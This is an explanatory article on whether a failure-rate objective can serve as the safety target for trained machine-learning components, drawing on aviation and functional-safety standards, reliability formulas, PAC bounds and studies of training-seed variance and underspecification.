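# Quantified Failure Rates as an Assurance Objective for Machine-Learning Components

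## What a failure-rate objective is and why it is disputed for machine learning

A failure-rate objective is an upper limit on how often a part of a system may fail per use, per hour or per flight. Engineers and regulators accept that a part, such as a valve or a circuit board, has met this objective if the evidence shows that it fails dangerously less often than the limit. Engineers seldom set such limits for software, and civil aviation's software standards deliberately omit failure probabilities. Machine-learning components (trained models together with the code that prepares their inputs and interprets their outputs) are software, but anyone with suitable test data can estimate how often they are wrong. The people who build and certify these components disagree about whether a low enough failure rate can serve as the safety target.

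### From a hazard to a tolerable probability

Safety engineers try to show that the remaining risk is low enough to accept, rather than promise that nothing will ever go wrong. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, gives the example of a pavement delivery robot, which people may accept despite the occasional accident if its makers can show that accidents are rare and much less frequent than those that human operators cause.

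To turn that idea into a number, analysts list the hazards, judge how severe the worst credible effect of each would be, and assign it a tolerable probability, which is lower for more severe effects. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives an example from an airport taxiway. A forward-facing camera feeds a trained model that looks for "no entry" signs, and the system warns the pilots when the aircraft approaches one. The hazard is that the system gives no warning and the crew does not know it has failed. Because the pilots are also watching for signs themselves, the assessment classifies the effect as minor, which means it may occur about once in a thousand flight hours. That limit applies to the whole warning function, so failures of the camera, the computer and the model all count towards it.

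The scale for large aeroplanes comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out one acceptable way to show that aircraft systems are safe.

| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
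| Hazardous | Much smaller margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

These are averages over the whole life of all aircraft of a type, and they make most sense at that scale. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years log 90 million hours in total. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a given failure condition would occur about nine times in the life of that fleet. At 10⁻⁹, the chance that it ever occurs is roughly 9%. For the hazardous and catastrophic classes, the FAA may accept a calculated result of up to three times the limit, because failure data for components are seldom precise.

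The numbers come from a fairly rough calculation. When British regulators certified Concorde in the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that such causes should together produce fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. A ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on each catastrophic failure condition leaves room for a hundred such conditions within that total. The calculation does not depend on whether the component is a pump, a program or a neural network.

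Outside aviation, the common reference is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It grades each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour for functions that operate continuously or often, and to a range of probabilities of failing when needed for functions that are needed no more than once a year.

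| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of dangerous failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Even for conventional equipment, the FAA generally considers a calculation alone too weak to show that a catastrophic condition is improbable enough. With narrow exceptions, it also does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A supplier who offered only a failure rate for a trained model would therefore be providing less evidence than makers of conventional equipment, such as hydraulic pumps, already have to provide.

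### Hardware gets a rate, software gets a process

The two kinds of part are treated differently because they fail for different reasons. A *random failure* happens at an unpredictable time, as when a relay wears out after an unknown number of switchings. A *systematic failure* has a fixed cause in the design, the data or the specification, and recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. For example, a program that reads feet as metres will do so every time. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, makes the same distinction. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that the standard covers both kinds of failure in hardware but only systematic failures in software.

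Engineers can estimate the random failure rate of a part such as a relay by running many copies and recording how long each one lasts. They then combine the rates of all the parts, usually in a fault tree (a diagram of which combinations of failures lead to the hazard), and check that the combined rate stays under the limit.

Counting failures looks much less useful for a systematic fault. If a tester finds the confusion of feet and metres, it makes sense to fix it, and the old count then no longer describes the current program. The FAA also notes that a complex system has too many states to test exhaustively. Developers therefore rely on *development assurance*, which covers all the planned work of finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous that work has to be. Aviation has five development assurance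 levels, from E for functions with no effect on safety to A for those whose failure would be catastrophic.

Cars have four automotive safety integrity levels, A to D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the standard's list of error-handling methods for software, which shows what rigour means in practice. Graceful degradation, where a system sheds functions instead of stopping completely, is highly recommended from level C upward, while independent parallel redundancy is highly recommended only at level D. Nothing in such a list requires a developer to show that the finished program fails less than once in a given number of hours. Delseny and colleagues describe the underlying principle that stricter rules should leave fewer faults, few enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. This is a belief about what careful work achieves and is not backed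 by a measurement.

The same judgement of how severe a failure would be determines both the hardware's failure-rate objective and the software's level of rigour. But according to Pai, engineers have so far allocated and verified numerical objectives only for hardware.

### The terms of a numerical claim

Claiming a failure rate for a trained model requires a few more terms, which the sign detector can illustrate.

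A *failure* is an output that violates the component's stated requirement, and a *failure mode* is one distinct way of failing. The detector, for example, can miss a sign or report one that is not there. The modes seldom matter equally, but a single accuracy figure does not distinguish them. In Delseny and colleagues' example of a pedestrian detector, missing a person is catastrophic, whereas reporting one who is not there causes a needless hard stop, which they class as major.

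The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the component fails on one input drawn from its operating conditions. If the detector misses two of every thousand signs, its probability of failure on demand is 0.002 for the missed-sign failure mode.

The phrase "drawn from its operating conditions" matters because a component's failure probability depends on its *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs it meets in use. This includes, for instance, the share of signs that the detector sees through fog. Suppose the detector misses one sign in a hundred in fog and one in a thousand in clear air. The same model then misses 0.28% of signs at an airport where 20% of encounters happen in fog, more than double the 0.11% it misses at an airport where 1% do.

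The conversion from failures per demand to failures per hour also depends on the profile. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a recognizer that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. It would fail 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. Both rates are far above the lower half of the aviation scale.

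*Confidence* is how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the rate is below its limit. If the detector finds 3,000 signs in a row without a miss, and those signs are independent draws from the operational profile, the run supports a limit of one miss in a thousand with about 95% confidence. A run of 300 signs without a miss supports the same limit with only about 26% confidence.

### Why a trained model fits neither route

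Aviation's standards committees have started with supervised learning, as has most of the work on certification. In supervised learning, people collect examples, such as photographs with the signs marked by hand. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its answers agree well with the marks, by an error measure the developers chose. The developers freeze the parameters before installing the model, so the same image always produces the same answer.

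Developers want to know a model's *generalization error*, its expected loss on new inputs from a given distribution. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of one, this is the failure probability. Nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing the whole distribution, so developers estimate it from a sample that they kept out of training. They do not expect the estimate to be zero. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that distant objects and bad weather make images ambiguous, human annotators make mistakes, and learning methods tend to do well on common situations at the expense of rare ones. *Planning for Mistakes*, from the same Carnegie Mellon textbook, advises designers to think of the model as an unreliable component that may go wrong for unknown reasons at unknown times, which is close to how engineers talk about a relay.

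The software route assumes that developers can write down what the component should do and then check each refinement of the design against that specification. The first step is difficult for a trained model because much of the specification consists of examples, and Salay and colleagues observe that a set of examples is necessarily incomplete. They concede that a team can still state in full that the car must identify pedestrians, and can carefully specify what data it needs. But they doubt that anyone could write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like, and this difficulty is a large part of the reason for using machine learning. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, object to conventional safety assessment on similar grounds, because it works from design documents or code, while the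 model's behaviour comes from data.

Developers often like this looseness, but the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) warns that it becomes a problem for rare events, because a hazard that rarely appears in the examples is barely specified. Developers following the guidance must set explicit requirements for the model's performance and robustness and tie them to the particular outputs on which safety depends, rather than rely on a general accuracy score.

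There is a second difficulty, and I would not expect better paperwork to remove it.

 

A team can follow the prescribed process in full and still produce a model that misses one sign in five hundred. A reviewer would find no error to correct, because some misses are an expected result of the method. The National Academies add that formal proof does not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing, part of which estimates error rates. A team that takes the process route therefore still ends up with a measured error rate, but has no agreed way to decide whether it is good enough.

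The hardware route supplies that decision, but it too suits machine-learning components poorly. A frozen model does not wear out. Two copies of it fail on the same images, so adding a spare, the usual remedy for an unreliable part, gives no protection against these failures. Whether they count as random or systematic is disputed. Demonstrating a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone would take an impractical amount of testing. Salay and colleagues also think it unlikely that more or better training data alone could bring the error rate low enough for the highest integrity levels.

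Standards bodies have been slow to settle the dispute. Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that the European railway software standard EN 50128 recognizes artificial intelligence only at SIL 0, below the levels that carry a safety integrity requirement. In aviation, Pai (2023) told a mailing list of safety engineers, in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, that the committees drafting the new guidance were already split over whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates at all. The European regulator, EASA, had accepted both ideas in a concept paper, and Pai thought this contradicted its position on ordinary software. Two years later the guidance was still in draft, and Pai expected it to require a numerical objective as well as a development assurance level.

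### The three main answers

Can a sufficiently low failure rate, then, be the assurance target for a trained model?

- Rareness is the target: Delseny and colleagues argue that standards should recognize the random element in a model's errors and put an acceptable error rate in its specification, much as they do for hardware.
- Rareness is one part of the argument: on the approach in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), developers build an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use, from diverse evidence about the causes of failure and the measures against them, and a low rate can be only one item in it.
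- Rareness is the wrong target: according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), software fails systematically, so hardware-style failure rates are infeasible to measure for a model and would not expose the design faults that cause the harm.

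## Deciding whether a trained model has a failure probability

Engineers who reject failure rates for trained models usually begin by noting that a frozen model always produces the same output for the same image. Pai adds that such a network stores nothing from previous images, so nothing earlier in the flight can change its output.

The sign detector's misses therefore look like systematic failures. Hendrik Schäbe's *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025) quotes the practical test in IEC 61508 that only a change to the design, the process, the operating procedures or the documentation can remove such a failure. Replacing the detector with a fresh copy would not remove the misses, so someone has to retrain it, change the code around it or restrict its use.

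The last step of the objection is that the detector is either always right or always wrong on any given image, so the probability of a miss on that image is 0 or 1. A figure such as one in a thousand then seems to describe nothing.

### Where the randomness comes from

People who defend the number accept all of this about the model and look at its inputs instead. No one decides in advance which signs an aircraft will meet, or in what light. If inputs arrive at random and the model is wrong on some of them, its failures arrive at random too. Pai's definition puts this into a formula:

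p = Σ w(x) · P(x)

Here x is one possible input, and P(x) is the probability that the model receives it in use. w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum runs over all possible inputs, so the failure probability is the total probability of the inputs on which the model is wrong. For inputs that vary continuously, an integral over a probability density replaces the sum.

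Suppose an airport presents the detector with only five situations, and each situation always produces the same image of a sign.

| Situation | P(x) | Detector's answer | w(x) | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.900 | Sign | 0 | 0 |
| Night, sign lit | 0.070 | Sign | 0 | 0 |
| Fog | 0.020 | Sign | 0 | 0 |
| Low sun behind the sign | 0.008 | No sign | 1 | 0.008 |
| Snow on part of the sign | 0.002 | No sign | 1 | 0.002 |

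The detector's failure probability is 0.010, although the only random thing here is which situation comes next. In 100 independent encounters, it misses one sign on average and has about a 63% chance of missing at least one.

If the team in the example retrains the detector to cope with low sun, and nothing else changes, p falls to 0.002. The old figure is still correct for the old model, which answers the complaint that a failure count is useless once someone has fixed the fault. The team has to establish the new model's figure afresh, because retraining could just as easily have made the detector fail in fog.

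An engineer who had this table would have little need for p. They could fix the two bad rows, or tell crews not to rely on the detector at sunset. No such table exists for real images, since a camera image contains so many pixel values that the same image practically never recurs. The probability is useful because it covers failures that nobody can list.

Hardware differs less from a trained model in this respect than the standards' vocabulary suggests. Schäbe explains that engineers use probability for hardware because too many influences act on a failure for anyone to describe them all. A relay obeys the laws of physics, and its "random" failure would look much less random to someone who knew every flaw in its contacts. So determinism alone doesn't justify giving the relay a failure rate but not the model. A better reason is that two copies of the model fail on the same image, whereas two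 relays usually wear out at different times.

Some engineers doubt that trained models are deterministic. In a mailing-list exchange, Bruce Hunter suggested that machine-learning failures have deterministic causes in the learning process, the environment and the data. Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, asked whether he was sure, given that networks perform trillions of operations on rounded numbers and nobody can trace the effects of the rounding. Rounding is repeatable if the same processor performs the same operations in the same order, but parallel hardware may vary the order. The formula still applies if w(x) is the fraction of times that input x produces a wrong answer. For example, a detector that missed the snow-covered sign only half the time would have a failure probability of 0.009.

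Continued learning is a more serious problem. From the 1990s NASA flew an MD-11 airliner in which a neural network turned the pilots' ordinary control inputs into engine-thrust commands. According to Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, engineers trained the network beforehand and it kept adapting in flight. In such a network, w(x) can change from minute to minute, so a figure measured before take-off may no longer hold by landing. ARP6983, the aviation standard now in preparation, avoids the problem for now because its first issue would cover only models trained offline (Pai, 2023).

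### An old argument about ordinary software

The formula does not depend on training, so it also applies to a hand-written program, where w(x) marks the inputs that trigger a bug. Before the current interest in machine learning, researchers in software reliability, with Bev Littlewood among the best known, used the same argument to give conventional programs a probability of failure. Their concepts of an operational profile and a probability of failure on demand were later used in work on neural networks. Pai cites a 2023 paper by Dong, Huang and colleagues that bases reliability measures for image classifiers on both concepts.

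Schäbe's work on hardware gives the argument some support. He calls a systematic failure deterministic only in the sense that it can be traced to one definite cause. The failure still happens at a random time, because it depends on when the environment triggers it. A system may contain an error, for instance in its software, that stays dormant until an outside influence activates it. Or a designer may make a part too weak, and it breaks from fatigue when a properly sized part would have survived. The sign detector at sunset resembles the dormant error, although Schäbe's paper covers only hardware and does not discuss machine learning.

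However, he does not advocate simply giving systematic failures a rate. He writes that nobody has ever described them with probabilistic models, because nobody knows how, and that such models do not work at all for some of these failures.

Schäbe also acknowledges that there is little support for the standards' alternative, their lists of measures against systematic failures. Experts compiled the lists from experience, and no one has proved that the measures suffice, or that the stricter list for a higher integrity level is strict enough. He gives the example of burn-in, in which a manufacturer runs new parts for a while so that the bad ones fail early. IEC 61508 requires it at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and ISO 26262 requires it from level C upward, but the aviation hardware standard does not mention it. An engineer who insists on process for a trained model because failure rates for software are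 unproven is therefore relying on measures that are also unproven.

Statistical claims about software still face opposition. Ladkin wrote in 2024 that statistical techniques could in theory be used to evaluate safety-related software but remained controversial. He also pointed out that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle a "black box", a program whose internal workings nobody can analyse, and that engineers tend to regard a trained model as one. Sceptics can ask for a careful reading of ordinary code instead of counting failures, but they have less to propose for a trained model because it offers much less to read.

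### What the definition needs

The formula gives a definite number only if P(x) and w(x) are themselves definite, and each can fail to be.

P(x) has to stay roughly the same for as long as anyone relies on the failure probability. Schäbe describes two ways in which a probability can stop applying when equipment moves from the laboratory into use. In the milder case, the equipment has a different failure probability, as a mechanical part does under a heavier load. The detector would likewise have a different one at an airport with more low sun. In the worse case, he argues, the equipment no longer has a failure probability at all. His examples include an attack by a hacker and a circuit exposed to high voltage from a railway's power supply that it was never built to withstand. The circuit fails at once, which makes the laboratory figures worthless.

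The hacker is the more convincing example. Someone who wants the detector to fail will look for an image on which w(x) is 1, and the mix of images in ordinary traffic doesn't show how often anyone will try. In 2019, Ladkin similarly saw no well-defined probability in cybersecurity that anyone could hope to measure. The high-voltage case looks more like missing data. The circuit fails with probability 1 when the voltage reaches it, but the engineer doesn't know how often that happens.

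For a trained model, a new sign design or dirt on the camera lens is a row missing from the table, and a team that thinks of it can add it. Pai argues that teams should include abnormal and extreme inputs in the description of the operating conditions and count failures on them towards the total. This only works for inputs that someone has thought of. Schäbe relies on hazard analysis to find such influences, but reports that the standards' guidance on it varies greatly in depth and in how well it applies to new technology.

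The definition does not require inputs to be independent. Pai concedes that successive images from a moving aircraft resemble each other, so a miss on one makes a miss on the next more likely. The long-run share of misses can still stay the same. Suppose that encounters in the five-situation example come in blocks of ten, with the same light throughout each block. The detector still misses one sign in a hundred on average, but the chance of any miss in 100 encounters drops from 63% to about 10%, and misses come ten at a time. Anyone who uses p to calculate the chance of several misses in a row has to account for this dependence.

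The term w(x) can be evaluated only if someone can say what the right answer was. A person can easily check a sign beside a taxiway, but it is harder to judge a model that gives a stream of answers about something that moves. In 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the system had sensed an obstacle, but its classification kept changing and resetting during the five seconds before the collision. An analyst could count one failure, one for every wrong label, or none until the vehicle had run out of room to brake. Each choice gives a different p for the same software. The developers have to specify how to count failures in the requirement before they collect any data, because otherwise they could choose the count that makes the figure look best.

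The last condition concerns how long the component will be in use. Pai defines the probability as the share of wrong answers in an infinite sequence of random inputs, so it describes a finite period well only if the period contains many inputs. Suppose an aircraft with the example detector meets 2,000 signs a year. It should miss about 20 of them, but if the encounters are independent, 15 or 25 misses would be unremarkable. A fleet of 100 such aircraft should miss about 2,000, and the total would seldom differ from that by more than 5% by chance. Aviation's objectives are averages over whole fleets, so this definition suits them. The probability is much less informative for a landing system that will run once, on a single spacecraft.

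P(x) is also harder to keep steady over long use. Signs change, airports expand, and a month of data misses most of the seasons. Pai proposes stating the period over which the inputs should remain stable and claiming a constant failure probability only for that period. If failures are rare, the period may be too short for more than a handful to occur.

### Failures nobody has defined

The strongest case against giving a trained model a failure probability is Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in March 2023. She objects to using hardware-style failure rates for any software. She adds that models behave non-deterministically, and that their growing scale and complexity make hardware techniques even less suitable.

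This claim is not true of all trained models. A frozen component with a narrow task, known operating conditions and a clear right answer has a failure probability, and developers routinely estimate it. This holds even if the component's behaviour is non-deterministic, because w(x) can take fractional values.

Her argument is much stronger for systems that lack those features. She was writing mainly about general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which people use for many different tasks. She argues that evaluating their risk becomes intractable without a defined range of use. In terms of the formula, there is no agreed P(x). She proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, which means stating the conditions in which an AI system should work properly. Those conditions are part of what a developer needs to define a failure probability, but the developer also needs to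 know how often each one occurs.

Khlaaf also complains that existing frameworks and metrics have failed to quantify or even describe the new ways in which AI systems fail and cause harm. The formula doesn't solve this problem, because w(x) can be set to 1 only after someone has decided that the output counts as a failure. It therefore counts a harm that nobody has foreseen as a success, and does the same with harm from a system that does what its makers asked. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car required to get into the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. A car that cut in sharply to reach its lane would satisfy the first requirement every time, so its failure rate for lane positioning would look excellent.

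Even when a trained model has a failure probability, that number can hide a design fault. In the five-situation example, the detector misses every sign with the sun behind it, yet its overall failure probability is only 1%. A developer who looked only at the total would not discover this fault, which could repeatedly affect a pilot who taxis west every evening.

Khlaaf herself defines risk by the severity and probability of a hazard. In one example, she considers a language model whose output systematically favours or harms certain groups, and classes the hazard as "occasional", with a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. Such bias is clearly a systematic failure. If an analyst may say how often it leads to harm, then in principle an analyst may also say how often a component gives the wrong answer. Her argument then reduces to a warning that the component's figure covers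 only the failures that someone has defined, under the conditions they have described.

### Where aviation stands

In 2023, Pai reported a split in the standards committees along the same lines as the older one over conventional software. The two sides seem to disagree even about whether a model is deterministic. The web page of the European committee, run by the standards body EUROCAE, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. Pai, whose work has informed the committees' drafts, argues from the premise that a frozen model is deterministic.

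EASA has kept process-based assurance and added performance measurement. In its guidance, it asks for *learning assurance*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as all the actions that give enough confidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. Learning assurance resembles development assurance for software, but its purpose is to reach a required level of performance. Pai (2025) interprets EASA's March 2024 concept paper as a proposal to tie a model's performance metrics to the numerical objectives from the safety assessment, but he finds no explanation in it of how to get from one to the other.

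Pai thinks it is inconsistent to accept failure rates for models and refuse them for ordinary software. Logically he is right, because if random inputs are enough to give a model a failure probability, they are enough to give a program one too. EASA's reasons for treating models differently are practical. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a model's performance depends heavily on its data, and that developers may struggle to describe its behaviour fully by refining requirements, as they would for a conventional system. These are good reasons to want a measured failure probability for a model, but they do not show that a conventional program lacks one, only that its developers have other ways to look for its faults.

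The committees' standard, which will be published as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, has been delayed. The joint committee dates from 2019, and EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish by 31 December 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September that year. By then SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) had moved the target to June 2026, and in February 2026 Werner and colleagues still expected publication within the year.

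EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA plans a second proposal to apply them to individual areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. In the meantime, applicants have the concept paper. EASA says it is not definitive guidance, but the agency can refer to it in a particular certification project.

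In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a draft of the next version of that paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. This will make it harder to decide whether a trained model has a failure probability. A sign detector that only warns the crew has little influence on which images it receives next, but a model that steers the aircraft partly determines which situations it will meet. The input distribution P(x) then depends on the model, and a new version of the model can change both the answers and the inputs at once.

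## Finding what the probability is taken over: data sampling, stochastic training and ill-posed problems

When a supplier says that a sign detector "fails once in a thousand", the figure could describe the model installed in the aircraft, the models the supplier's training method typically produces, or the outcome of a single test. An assurance target concerns the installed model, whose failure rate can differ greatly from the other two figures.

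### Three probabilities behind one figure

Training is partly random. The team trains on whichever examples it happened to collect, and the algorithm makes random choices, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the *random seed* fixes those choices. Repeating the procedure with a new seed or new data produces a different model with its own failure probability. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, therefore distinguishes between a model's error rate on a test set, its true error rate, and the average true error rate over many training runs.

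| What varies | What stays fixed | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in use | The model | How often the installed detector fails |
| Training data and seed | The training procedure | How good the procedure's models tend to be |
| Test samples | The model | How far a test score may lie from the detector's failure probability |

Test scores vary between test samples even when the model stays the same. A detector that misses one sign in a thousand has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 independent signs, and an 8% chance of missing three or more. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* points out that the lower the target failure rate, the more exact the estimate has to be.

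The average over training runs is easier to misread. Suppose a steady training procedure produces ten models that each miss one sign in a thousand, while an erratic procedure produces nine models that never miss and one that misses one sign in a hundred. Both procedures have an average miss rate of 10⁻³. The supplier ships one model on 100 aircraft, each of which encounters 2,000 signs a year. With the steady procedure, the fleet misses about 200 signs a year. With the erratic one, it has a 90% chance of missing none and a 10% chance of missing about 2,000.

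Averaging the failure rate over production makes more sense for pumps than for machine-learning models. A fleet contains many different pumps, so the good ones offset the bad, but it normally carries copies of a single model, so nothing offsets a bad one. An average failure rate of 10⁻³ guarantees only that at most one model in ten has a rate of 10⁻² or worse, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 10⁻³. The erratic procedure reaches this limit, since one in ten of its models has a rate of 10⁻².

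The average is still useful to a team choosing between procedures before it has trained anything. Someone who knew nothing about which model the supplier had shipped would also be right to put the probability that it misses its first sign at one in a thousand. But the supplier can test the shipped model. If it were the bad one, a test on 300 signs would show at least one miss about 95% of the time.

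### What a finite sample leaves out

At the airport in the earlier example, snow covered part of the sign in 0.2% of encounters. A team that trains on 1,000 images drawn at random from all encounters can expect two with snow on the sign, and has a 14% chance of getting none. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 encounters, even 10,000 random images have a 37% chance of not including it.

Rare situations can together be common enough to matter, even if each one alone is not. Suppose there are 1,000 rare situations, each of which turns up once in 100,000 encounters. One encounter in a hundred then involves one of them. A training set of 10,000 images would include about 95 of these situations. The remaining 905 would still account for about 0.9% of encounters, so the detector would encounter a situation missing from its training data about once in every 110 signs.

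A network won't necessarily fail in conditions missing from its training data. One trained on signs in rain and snow may well cope with sleet. But Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, say that how neural networks generalize from their training data is largely unpredictable, and that a network may give wrong answers even on inputs it was trained on. Salay and colleagues warn that a perfectly representative training set may still contain too few safety-critical cases, because they are rare. A team can collect extra pictures of snow, which helps training. It then needs a separate test set with the normal share of snow, or a way to reweight the results, because otherwise the measured failure rate applies to an airport with far more snow than the real one.

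In learning theory, a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of a finite training set, the trained model has a failure probability of at most ε. "Approximately" refers to ε, which bounds a probability over inputs, and "probably" refers to δ, which bounds a probability over training sets.

The simplest version has a short proof. Suppose the algorithm chooses from a list of N candidate models, fixed in advance, and picks one that answers all n training examples correctly. A candidate whose failure probability exceeds ε gets n independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most N such candidates, so the chance that any of them passes is at most N · e^(−εn). To keep that chance at or below δ, the team needs

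n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = 10⁻³ and δ = 5%, a choice among 1,000 candidates requires about 9,900 examples. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the same formula requires about 22 billion examples. Theorists have tighter bounds, which don't count every setting the parameters could encode. But if developers fix a single candidate before drawing the examples, ln N is zero and the requirement drops to about 3,000. This is the same arithmetic as the run of 3,000 signs without a miss, and it explains why developers prefer to test a finished model on fresh data.

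A PAC guarantee is stronger than an average over training runs, because it limits the share of bad models. The version above also holds for any seed, because it covers every model the algorithm might pick. But with δ at 5%, up to one training set in twenty may produce a model above the limit, and the guarantee does not restrict how far above. The team can't tell from the guarantee whether its own training set is one of these. The guarantee would still hold if the detector missed five of the next hundred signs.

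The proof also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the operational profile. If a team photographed signs only in July, its guarantee covers only July conditions.

### When only the seed changes

Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network 500 times, each with a different seed, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%, so the seed alone could change accuracy by half a percentage point.

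Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and found that nearly all of the apparent difference between them was luck with particular test images. The best and worst test scores were 1.4 percentage points apart. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the networks in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points.

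Results on individual images suggest why. About 36.2% of the networks got one difficult image right, and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of the networks should have got both right, and 21.8% did. Jordan calculated how much the test scores would vary if the results on all images were independent in this way, and subtracted that variance from the observed variance. The remainder gave an estimate of the real differences between networks, a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points, compared with about 0.15 points for the test scores.

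This is reassuring about the randomness of training, but it also shows how easily a team could overstate a model's accuracy, perhaps unintentionally. The average network scored 94.42%, and some seeds scored above 95%. A team that trained many networks, shipped the best-scoring one and quoted its score would be claiming over 10% fewer errors than average, although the model would do about as well as the others on new images. The chosen model needs to be tested on images that weren't used to choose it.

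The experiment has limits as evidence for safety-critical components. Jordan varied only the seed, so the results don't show the effect of changing the training set. The networks also had an error rate of about 5.6%. A standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points is small compared with that, but as a probability it is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times a target of 10⁻⁴. The differences between seeds probably shrink as networks improve, but we can't tell from CIFAR-10 by how much.

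Networks with the same failure rate can also fail on different inputs. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) makes this point about training runs whose test accuracy is nearly equal. In a larger study, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on average two of the networks gave different answers on 16% of the images.

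The researchers then tested the networks on harder images, some from ImageNet with severe artificial damage and others from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network trained on much more data. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
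|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies differed more than twenty times as much as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training pipeline *underspecified*, meaning that it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

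They found a similar pattern in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. That camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and measured accuracy varies more in small samples. The researchers accounted for this and still found the extra variation hard to explain by chance (p = 0.007).

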